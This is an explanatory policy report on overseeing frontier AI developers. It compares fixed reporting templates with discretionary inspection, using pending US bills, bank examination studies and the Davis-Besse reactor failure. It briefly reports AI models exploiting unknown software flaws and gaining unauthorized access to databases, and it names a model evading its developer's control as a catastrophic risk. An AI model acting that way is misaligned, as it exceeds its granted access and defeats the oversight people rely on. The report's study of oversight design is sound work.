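# Which frontier AI risk indicators can be standardized and which need discretionary inspection

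## What do governments want to know about AI developers, and how do they find out?

Governments that oversee advanced artificial intelligence depend on information held by a few private companies. Officials can send every company the same form, asking, for example, how many arithmetic operations went into training its newest model, and get back a figure such as 3 × 10^26. They can also send an examiner to ask the managers who approved the model's release, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", a question bank examiners already put to bankers. The figure means much the same to any later reader, while the managers' answer depends on who asked, who was in the room and what the examiner thought to ask next.

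Forms cost little and let an official compare companies, but a company can answer every question truthfully and still have a problem that no question covers. Conversations can uncover such problems, but they take up the time of skilled people, whom governments struggle to hire, and two examiners may reach different conclusions about the same company. A regulator with a limited budget has to decide which facts to collect through forms and which through conversations.

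### The companies and the worry

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, but legislation needs a more precise definition. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, defines a frontier model as one whose developer has used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. The heavier duties fall on companies that also meet two financial thresholds. A "large" developer, with its affiliates, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years; for a "very large" one the figures are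 $5 billion and $10 billion. A few figures that a company can report on a form would therefore determine whether the law covers it, before officials make any inquiries.

The same text indicates what legislators fear. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It lists three ways this could happen: the model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

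*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), points to models that have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The signatories were campaigning for mandatory audits, and their claim is somewhat overstated because several states already require disclosures. But the letter distinguishes two things officials need to learn about, the models and the people who run the companies, and the second is much harder to standardize.

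### Forms, supervisors and inspectors

A risk indicator is an observable fact or measurement used to judge how much danger a developer's activities pose. For example, a huge training run is not harmful in itself, but officials care about it because more computation has tended to produce more capable models.

A fixed template is a form that every company fills in, with the same defined fields for each. The shared definitions make the answers comparable. Self-reporting is the weakness, because the official sees only what the company enters. Whether a fact belongs in the template depends chiefly on whether two competent people would enter the same answer and whether that answer tracks any danger.

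Supervision combines broad powers to obtain information with discretion over how to act on it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research group GovAI, the legal scholar Peter Wills traces this model to bank regulation. Bank supervisors may read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level and review new products before release. They can then choose to offer informal guidance, require a change of practice or begin formal enforcement, which gives companies a reason to share information early.

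For AI, Wills would start by legally prohibiting certain activities, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power, unless the company submits to supervision. Companies would first file regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more about any system or practice that worried them and sit in on internal meetings. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Forms can therefore be the first layer of supervision, and regulators rarely have to choose only one of the two methods. Wills argues largely by analogy with other industries, including banking, aviation and nuclear power. He concedes that supervisors may decide arbitrarily or defer to an industry that pays far better than government does, and that the confidential material they hold may attract hackers.

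Supervisors usually divide their work into off-site review of filed reports and on-site work, which means gathering private information directly from the company. Despite the name, an examiner can do on-site work remotely, over a video call with a login to the company's document store.

In a discretionary inspection, officials or appointed assessors choose what to see, whom to question and how far to investigate. They can do this remotely, for example by reading a company's test logs and following up on odd results. An auditor who visits the company's offices to complete a fixed checklist is not doing a discretionary inspection.

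An inspector does not need to be permanently stationed at an AI company, because the evidence is largely files, logs and what staff remember, most of which can be examined elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which people often picture when they imagine strict AI regulation, keeps resident inspectors at power plants, which makes sense where the hazard lies in pumps and pipework. Among bank regulators, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has tended to station examiners inside large banks, while British regulators mostly have not. At AI companies, the clearest case for working on site is work on a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so an examiner who needs direct access to them should probably go to the company.

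### Seven candidate indicators

Proposals for overseeing frontier developers rely on much the same information. Seven candidate indicators cover most of it, and each signals a different danger.

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A very large total warns officials that a model may be powerful enough to do serious harm, before anyone has tested it.
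- A model inventory is a list of the models that a company holds, including those it has never released. It guards against a dangerous system that nobody outside the company knows about.
- Security controls are the measures that protect a model's weights and the systems around them. Weak controls mean that a criminal group or a foreign government could steal the model and use it without any safeguards.
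- Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. The danger is a model that damages the company's systems, slips out of its staff's control or speeds up the building of its successors while outsiders see nothing.
- New capabilities are things that a model can do and earlier models could not. Officials look here for help with weapons, for hacking skill and for the ability to evade oversight.
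- Safety culture is the set of shared habits and values that decide how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. A poor one shows up as rules that everyone has signed and nobody follows under deadline.
- The quality of decisions concerns how a company's leaders weigh the evidence before they train, use or release a model. It is meant to catch the company that ran all the right tests and then talked itself out of the results.

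Legislators already want some of this information. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish how it judges whether a model has a dangerous capability, how it decides on release and internal use, how it secures the weights, and what governance practices ensure that it does all this.

A common way to sort the seven is to collect the first three on forms and leave the other four to inspectors. Compute is a count, an inventory is a list, and security controls seem to suit a checklist. What a model does inside the company, what it has newly learned to do, how staff behave under pressure and how a decision was made all seem to need someone who can ask follow-up questions. Wills leans the same way, suggesting that supervisors could learn of capability gains that a developer has not publicized and watch how developers use AI tools themselves.

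This sorting is a hypothesis, and either of its two claims could be wrong. The first is that a regulator can rely on the compute, inventory and security fields without an inspection. But a documented control can fail in practice, and a company can leave a model off its inventory because someone decided it was only an experiment. The second claim is that no reasonable set of fields would tell a regulator much about the remaining four. Legislators have started to act as though this is too pessimistic, at least for internal deployment. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a federal bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request companies' internal metrics on AI-driven development, including estimates of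 how much work goes through without human review and the methods behind those estimates. If such metrics can be made comparable across companies, the form can cover part of internal deployment.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The binding American rules are state laws. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. Like New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, it relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Bailey thinks mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that moves faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies,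 also finds signs of a consensus forming around published frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

A published framework fits neither of the two methods very well. The law names the topics and the company writes the text, so two frameworks may not be comparable the way two completed templates would be, and only the company has chosen what to look at. Ziosi and her co-authors call the Californian design "trust but verify": companies, which hold most of the expertise, devise their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have power to check the claims. They acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. So far the state has done more to set up disclosure than to set up checks.

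Congress is considering three major proposals on frontier AI and has enacted none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December.

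The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in placing government officials inside AI companies, where evaluators would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, could also limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require set levels of human oversight. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, described the purpose as having outsiders check the companies' work.

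Hashim and colleagues, however, describe the evaluators' job as testing, which bears directly on new capabilities and internal deployment. Testing would tell officials less about safety culture, unless the evaluators also had the authority to ask why a manager had overruled a warning. Timing is the bigger weakness. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, they would not have taken effect until the middle of 2028.

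Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, independent verification organizations would do the checking instead of government staff. The July text of FRONTIER would require each organization to get a government license, for which it would have to file a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intended to use. Its remit would extend well beyond testing to include a very large developer's governance practices. Still, an assessor that must declare its methods in advance has less freedom to investigate a hunch than a bank examiner does.

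The quickest change is coming from a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Whether they can inspect at their own discretion or only work through checklists will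 depend on what each company lets them choose to examine.

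## What makes information fit for a fixed template?

A company can enter a count of training operations on a form without losing any information. Other facts, such as a manager's reasons for approving a release, lose detail when they are reduced to a form entry. Economists who study banks call the first kind "hard" information and the second "soft" information.

### Hard and soft information

Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, describe hard information as quantitative, easy to store and pass on impersonally, and with content that does not depend on how it was collected. Soft information lacks these properties. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, defines it more strictly as information that only the person who produced it can verify directly. His example is a loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company and come to believe that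 she is honest, prudent and hardworking. That belief may be the best available evidence of whether the company will repay, but the officer cannot prove it in a report to head office. A mortgage lender, by contrast, can decide mostly from the income on the applicant's tax returns.

Officials can always turn soft information into a number, but the number can leave out the most important fact. Suppose an inspector asks twelve engineers at each of two AI companies whether they would raise a safety concern that might delay a launch. At both companies ten say yes and two hesitate, so the inspector gives both 4 out of 5. At one company the two who hesitated are new recruits in unrelated teams, while at the other they run the tests on which the launch decision rests. The score omits this difference. A comment box would preserve it, but someone would then have to read and judge the comments, which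 is the work the score was meant to save.

A demand for hard information also changes what people bother to find out. In Stein's model, a loan officer in Little Rock decides how much effort to put into learning about local borrowers. If he runs his own small bank, he can lend on whatever he learns. If he works for a large one, managers above him may decide that prospects look better in Tulsa and move the money there. Because he cannot prove what he knows, his effort is wasted, so he makes less of it. When the information is hard, verifiable good news wins his office a bigger budget, and he may work harder than he would at his own bank. Stein adds that if staff can harden information by documenting it, they will write too many reports, at the expense of learning things that do not fit in one.

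The theory fits a pattern in banking. After two banks merge, the larger bank tends to lend less to small businesses, and the loans it drops are profitable on average. Merged banks may have other reasons for this, so the pattern is only suggestive evidence. A regulator can easily have the same problem. An inspector who suspects that a company's release meetings are a formality, but whose headquarters acts only on the template's completed fields, is in the same position as the officer in Little Rock.

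Soft information can become hard over time, however. Stein noted that credit-scoring models and commercial data firms were already hardening some information about small businesses. Someone may likewise find a good measure for a fact that AI regulators can now learn only by asking around.

### Is a precise question worth writing?

Even a fact that officials could define precisely may not be worth defining in advance. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives the economic analysis that most later work starts from. A rule, such as a speed limit, is defined before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, gets its content afterwards, when a court or an official judges what somebody did. Rules cost more to write and less to apply, so they are the better choice when the same situation keeps coming up, while standards suit cases that are rare and unlike each other.

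Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator spends $1.2 million defining a template field, including consultations and trial filings, and then $10,000 checking each answer. Without the definition, it would have no upfront cost but would spend $60,000 on expert time to interpret each company's free-form account. The definition saves $50,000 per filing, so it pays for itself after 24 filings.

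A fixed template suits information that officials will collect many times before its definitions become obsolete. This matters more than the number of companies, which is small in frontier AI. Suppose a regulator needs 24 filings to recover the cost of writing a definition, and the technology makes that definition obsolete after 18 months. Six companies filing once a year would take four years to reach 24 filings, but the same six filing every quarter would take one year. Training runs and security incidents recur often enough to justify a standard definition. A decision to release a model despite an ambiguous result on a bioweapons test might come up only once or twice a year across the whole industry, and never in quite the same form.

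Templates are also less useful when there are few companies. A bank regulator with thousands of filings can spot an odd one statistically, but with only six it is hard to tell what is normal. Officials will often learn more by comparing an AI company's filings with its own earlier ones than with its rivals'. A small industry also makes close inspection affordable.

Kaplow separates when a rule's content is set from how complex the rule is. A rule set in advance can be crude, like a single threshold, or long and full of exceptions. When a template field catches harmless cases and misses dangerous ones, the remedy may be a more detailed field rather than an inspector.

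*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this thinking to frontier AI. It treats rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum and considers how specific each requirement should be. A requirement can be more specific when people understand the risk well, when it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, and when companies need legal certainty. If companies' interests diverge from the public's, it is often better to have either specific rules or close oversight of how companies interpret principles.

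Schuett and colleagues then place nine safety practices, taken from a UK government list, on the spectrum. Requirements to report information about models should be "quite specific", because the categories are relatively clear, companies already publish summaries of their models, and they have commercial reasons to withhold information. Security controls belong near the middle, because they depend heavily on how a company implements them, but national security experts have written fairly prescriptive guidance. Requirements for dangerous capability tests and companies' safety frameworks should stay abstract for now. Writing in July 2024, Schuett and colleagues considered such testing more art than science. They expect requirements to become more specific as good practice emerges, and they concede that their tool is coarse and that many of their placements are uncertain.

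Schuett and colleagues mainly ask how precisely the law should state what companies must do, whereas a template needs precision about what companies must report. A law might tell companies only to keep risk acceptable and still require an exact count of training operations. A duty to submit "the results of dangerous-capability tests" is specific about what to send but leaves nearly everything inside the document to the company. A practice in the middle of the spectrum can also combine requirements that differ widely in how specific they can be. For vulnerability reporting, Schuett and colleagues found that requirements for ordinary software flaws could be fairly specific, while those for flaws peculiar to AI could not. Information therefore has to be sorted by individual field, not by practice.

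### Five tests for a field

A field that belongs on a fixed template has a defined unit, so that everyone counts the same thing. It is reliable (competent people give the same answer) and valid (the answer tracks a danger). Officials can check it against an independent record, and it stays valid once companies know that officials are watching it.

The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, which settles a question about what to count that two honest companies might have answered differently. "Number of safety incidents" has no such settled unit. If one flaw leads a model to give forty users the same dangerous instructions, a company could report one incident or forty. Until someone defines an incident, officials gain nothing by adding up the companies' answers.

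Reliability is harder to see because an unreliable answer looks the same on the page as a reliable one. Suppose the unit is clear and two reporters each label the same 50 incidents as serious or not serious.

| | Reporter B: serious | Reporter B: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter A: serious | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Reporter A: not serious | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

They agree on 40 incidents out of 50, or 0.80. But some of that agreement would happen even if neither had read the files. Each reporter calls 40% of incidents serious. If they handed out labels at random at that rate, both would say "serious" 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time and both would say "not serious" 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time, so they would agree on 0.52 of the incidents by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reporters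 actually fill:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.58 is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb, though the cut-offs are only a convention.

Suppose the two reporters work at rival companies that had identical sets of 50 incidents. Both companies report 20 serious incidents, even though the reporters disagree about ten of the 50, because their disagreements cancel out. If Reporter B instead read "serious" more narrowly, so that all ten disagreements ran the same way, agreement would still be 0.80 and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.60. But one company would report 25 serious incidents and the other 15. A regulator that ranked them would conclude that the first had two-thirds more serious incidents, when its reporter had only read "serious" more broadly. Officials therefore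 need to know the direction of the disagreements as well as kappa.

Raw agreement is more misleading when events are rare. If two reporters classify 50 incidents, agree that one is serious and 45 are not, and each alone calls two of the other four serious, they agree 92% of the time. Yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.29. The gravest incidents are likely to be rare, so high raw agreement about them is weak evidence that reporters classify them consistently.

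Nobody would notice if companies applied the same definition differently, because the people who file reports at rival companies never see the same files. A regulator could check this cheaply by sending every company the same fifty written cases once a year and comparing the labels. Where the labels differ, officials can add worked examples to the definition, or stop comparing totals across companies and look only at each company's trend. That trend is reliable only if the company has not changed how it interprets the definition.

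A mortgage applicant's income is hard information because the tax authority has an independent record of it. Such a record is useful even if officials don't check every filing, since a company that knows it exists has less reason to misreport. For an AI company, the independent record might be a cloud provider's bill. Records that the company keeps itself are weaker, but a log that software wrote at the time is still much better evidence than a summary that staff wrote after the regulator asked. Where no record exists, the template field contains only an opinion, and someone has to inspect the company to check it.

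A field can pass all of these tests and still be useless. The number of employees who completed a safety course has a clear unit, anyone would count it the same way, and the training software keeps a log, but it may not show how those employees behave under deadline. To establish that a field tracks danger, officials need cases in which the two changed together, and frontier AI has produced few catastrophes to learn from. Industries with long records get this wrong too. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had good indicator scores while acid was eating through the steel lid of its reactor.

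### When companies know that the number counts

A field can also lose its validity because a regulator starts relying on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it as a means of control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight decisions place on a social statistic, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

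Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a stark case of gaming. Inspectors can hope to catch this kind of deception. A harder problem is a company that reports truthfully but neglects everything it doesn't have to report, since it has broken no rule.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters say the money will make teachers work harder. Critics reply that teachers will drill the tested skills and drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The worker decides how to divide his effort, and each hour of work is a burden to him. The employer chooses how large a bonus to pay per unit of measured performance.

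If the measurement is perfectly accurate, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task makes the other more tiring, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. If the tasks do not interfere, C₁₂ is zero and the bonus should equal B₁. If they compete for the worker's effort, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller.

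If B₁ = 4, B₂ = 6 and the ratio is 0.5, the best bonus is 4 − 3 = 1, a quarter of what the measured work is worth. If B₂ rises to 10, the best bonus is −1, so the employer would do better to discourage the measured task even though it is useful. If the measurement also has random error and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is even closer to zero.

Delays in home remodelling are common and miserable, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the contracts surprisingly seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. In their model, a builder on a fixed fee will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks, but any bonus for speed pulls all of his attention to speed. If the job is worthless without some care that nobody can measure, the best bonus is zero. Commercial construction contracts often do include such bonuses, and Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is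 because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. They acknowledge that home remodelling contracts may lack them for another reason, which is that homeowners keep changing the design and would void the deadline anyway.

For a frontier developer, the bonus might be permission to release a model or avoiding a fine. Suppose a regulator penalizes companies that take more than 30 days to close a safety incident. The share of incidents closed on time will rise, but safety staff may achieve this by working faster or by settling for the first plausible cause, and the template field looks the same in both cases.

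A regulator can create this pressure without penalties by publishing the figures. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, a theoretical article in the *Review of Finance*, reaches a similar result for companies and investors. When a company discloses more hard information, such as earnings, its manager cuts intangible investment to make the earnings look better. The company is then worse run, even though total information has increased.

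These theories describe individuals on contracts and managers facing markets, and a regulated company differs from both. A developer that can raise billions of dollars can hire people for both the measured and the unmeasured work, which a lone teacher cannot. But the two kinds of work still compete for the few people who understand the newest models well enough to investigate them, and for senior managers' limited attention before a launch.

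The argument also fails when tasks help each other, because it depends on their competing for effort. For example, a developer that must report every internal use of an untested model has to keep a complete log, which also makes it easier for its safety team to investigate strange behaviour that no field covers. C₁₂ in the formula is then negative, and the best bonus is larger than it would be if the tasks were unrelated. A regulator designing a template should look for fields that help in this way.

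Companies can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured work to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could have one team for filings and another for open-ended safety research. This would help as long as the filings team could not take staff from the research team before a deadline, but a regulator cannot easily tell from a form whether that happens.

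Finally, the employer may have some other way to watch the unmeasured work, as commercial builders' clients do. An AI regulator can use inspection. According to *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from GovAI, supervision is appropriate only where no other approach can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could actually succeed. Read strictly, the first condition would keep inspectors away from anything that a template can measure. Inspection is still useful there, because a regulator can more safely penalize companies for closing incident files late if an inspector reads a sample of the closed files and checks whether anyone found the real cause. This protection is partial, since inspectors' ratings contain errors and companies can put on a show for visitors as well as on forms. Without it, a regulator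 that attaches heavy penalties to a few good fields could leave a company less safe than it would have been with no template at all.

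## What did nuclear and bank regulators learn from using both indicators and inspectors?

For decades, American nuclear and bank regulators have inspected companies and also collected standardized figures from them. Regulators in both industries have still missed serious problems. Banks have failed often enough for economists to measure how much the figures and the inspections each help detect problems.

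### How the nuclear regulator combines the two

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its current system for overseeing reactors, the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), since April 2000. The NRC's *ROP Framework* divides plant safety into seven areas, including preventing the events that start accidents, maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material, and security. In each area, the NRC combines figures from the plant's operator with findings from its own inspectors.

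Operators file their figures every quarter. The NRC publishes 16 indicators but keeps its security data confidential to avoid helping attackers. One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or nearly ten months of continuous running. Under the thresholds in the NRC's *Performance Indicators*, a plant is Green with up to 3 shutdowns, White above 3, Yellow above 6 and Red above 25. White means the plant is outside the normal range but still meets its safety objectives, and Red means it has lost a significant part of its safety margin.

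The NRC tries to base these thresholds on accident risk, but according to its inspection manual, some indicators have no Yellow or Red threshold because the agency could not tie them directly to risk data. For example, the indicator for unplanned power changes goes no higher than White.

Resident inspectors work at every plant, and specialists visit from regional offices. Under a baseline programme common to all plants, they inspect whatever the indicators cover poorly or not at all, check that the operator's figures are accurate, and review how well the operator finds and fixes its own problems. They also look at matters that affect every area, such as whether workers feel free to raise safety concerns.

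The NRC grades inspectors' findings by colour, as it does the shutdown count. When an inspector finds that an operator has fallen short, the inspector first decides whether the lapse is more than minor. If it is, it becomes a formal finding. The NRC then estimates how much the lapse raised the risk of an accident or weakened the plant's ability to cope with one, and grades the finding from Green to Red. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the procedure and was prompted by a June 2026 change to the first step.

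The NRC reviews both sets of colours every quarter and chooses among five levels of response. A single White indicator normally leads to a supplemental inspection of its cause, and a plant in serious decline can lose its licence. The NRC generally reserves fines for offences such as punishing workers who raise concerns or wilfully misreporting data. This eases the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because operators who report a bad number mostly face more scrutiny, while wilful misreporting can lead to a fine. Operators still have reason to want Green ratings, because extra inspections take time and money.

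The NRC (2026) assessed 95 reactors on their performance in 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 were in the top category and the other five had one or two items of low significance to resolve. The industry may be very safe, but ratings that rarely vary don't help officials decide where to look next. NRC staff also report that recent changes have reduced direct inspection effort, partly by having inspectors take the minimum number of samples and inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two.

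### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. Beside it, the company found a cavity with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches, running through the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel that should have held the nozzle upright. A thin stainless-steel lining that was not designed for this was holding in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Operators of such reactors add boric acid to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, and the acid had leaked through the cracked nozzle and corroded the steel. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

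Davis-Besse reported an indicator for this kind of trouble, the rate at which the reactor was losing coolant. The indicator turns White at half the leakage the plant's licence allows, which at Davis-Besse was 0.5 gallons per minute for leaks of unknown origin. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) puts the actual rate at 0.1 to 0.3 gallons per minute between May 1999 and February 2002, so the indicator stayed Green. But the danger depended on where the coolant went, which the indicator did not measure. Tests had shown that leaking boric acid could corrode steel by about four inches a year, even at leak rates too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly.

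The leak rate had reached 0.8 gallons per minute before the Reactor Oversight Process existed. If the indicator had been in use then, the plant would have been rated White and the NRC would have sent inspectors to investigate the cause. They might not have learned much, because the peak came mainly from a change to some pipework, which the company soon reversed.

Inspectors were already at the plant and knew a great deal, so this is not a simple argument for inspectors. Staff had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and another 11 times by February 2002. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, sometimes clogged within a day. In May 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown material that a laboratory identified as iron oxide, so steel was rusting somewhere in the building. Five consecutive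 inspection reports that year discussed the leakage or its effects. According to the last, nobody knew where the rust came from, and the company would search for the source when it next shut down to refuel, in spring 2000. The NRC has no record of any inspector checking how that search went.

During that shutdown the senior resident inspector learned of boric acid on the reactor lid, but he did not tell his supervisor or follow it up. He had reviewed the company's programme for controlling acid corrosion the year before and thought well of it, and he later remembered seeing only a modest amount of white crystals. The company's report described red-brown deposits, with an estimated 15 gallons on the rim of the vessel, and included photographs. GAO reproduces a picture of rust and acid on the lid, captioned as the one shown to the resident inspector.

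The NRC had another chance in early 2001, when a team arrived to examine how the company dealt with its own problems. The company wrote thousands of problem reports a year, so the team chose which to read from a list of short summaries. It passed over the report on the lid, whose summary mentioned boric acid leaking from some openings but left out the colour, the quantity and the photographs. Headquarters had a similar difficulty, because the NRC's running log of issues at the plant contained only two entries from the five 1999 inspection reports, both favourable to the company.

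Managers in the NRC's regional office regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and were preoccupied with weaker plants. The NRC's task force concluded that the resident inspectors had known most, if not all, of the facts needed to work out that the nozzles were leaking, but that nobody had put them together. It criticized the company even more harshly, in part for habitually treating the symptoms of leaks to keep the plant running.

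A problem at another plant led to the discovery of the damage at Davis-Besse. In spring 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, and the NRC asked operators of the reactors most likely to have the same fault to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse wanted to wait until its spring refuelling and got an extension to 16 February 2002. The inspection found cracks there too, and the repair exposed the cavity. An Energy Department summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, attributes that discovery to chance.

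According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two. Several were about training inspectors to ask more questions. Another was for the NRC to consider a new indicator for the number, duration and size of leaks that an operator had identified but not fixed, which would turn a clue that inspectors had neglected into a standard measure. The indicator might still have missed the problem at Davis-Besse, because staff there knew that coolant was escaping but had not found the source. In 2004 GAO was still urging the NRC to deal with the issues more aggressively.

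### How quickly does a bank examination go stale?

The corroded reactor shows how indicators and inspectors can fail together, but a single case can't show how often either one fails. Banking has thousands of institutions and hundreds of failures from which to estimate that. US banks file a standard report of their income and balance sheet, the call report, every quarter. Examiners also visit each bank and then give it a confidential rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The rating was called CAMEL, for capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, until regulators added sensitivity to market risk in 1997 and it became CAMELS.

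*A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) compared how well a statistical model and bank examiners' ratings would have warned of the bank failures of the late 1980s. The model used seven figures from the call report, such as capital, overdue loans and net income, each as a share of the bank's assets. Cole and Gunther fitted it to filings from the end of 1985 and the failures that followed, then applied it to filings from the end of 1987. The test covered 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990. Cole and Gunther ranked the banks from worst to best by the model and by the examiners' ratings, then counted how many of the failures were among the worst 10% on each list. Picking a random 10% of the banks would have caught about 10% of the failures.

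| Age of the ratings included | Banks | Failures among the worst 10% by examiners' rating | Failures among the worst 10% by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All ages | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Fresh ratings did about as well as the model, and the two-point gap in the first row represents a handful of banks at most. Once the sample included ratings three quarters old, the model did clearly better. Across all 9,880 banks, the 10% that the model ranked worst included about 215 of the 244 failures, compared with about 181 for the ratings. The gap was largest for the 2,008 banks whose ratings relied on data from 1986 or earlier, where the model identified 95% of failures and the ratings 59%.

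Examiners did not design the rating to predict failure, and its five-point scale is too coarse to rank thousands of banks precisely, so Cole and Gunther had to break ties by averaging the component scores. The model's success also depends partly on examiners, who make banks admit to losses and so correct the call report figures the model uses. Cole and Gunther's working paper recommended using such models alongside examinations, not in place of them, and they later returned to the comparison in a journal article, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998).

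An examination rating that predicts less accurately than a bank's latest filings may still contain information the filings lack. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) tested how long an old examination helps to predict the next one. As Lopez (1999) explains in *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*, they fitted two models for each year in a sample of ratings from 1989 to 1995. One used only banks' financial data, and the other added each bank's previous rating and the age of that rating. The researchers compared how well the two models forecast the following year's ratings.

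The old rating improved the forecasts until it was between 6 and 12 quarters old. It stopped helping sooner in 1990 and 1991, when the industry was under stress, and sooner still, after 3 to 6 quarters, for banks already rated 3 or worse. These ages are upper limits on a rating's usefulness, and Lopez suggests examining banks well before a rating reaches them.

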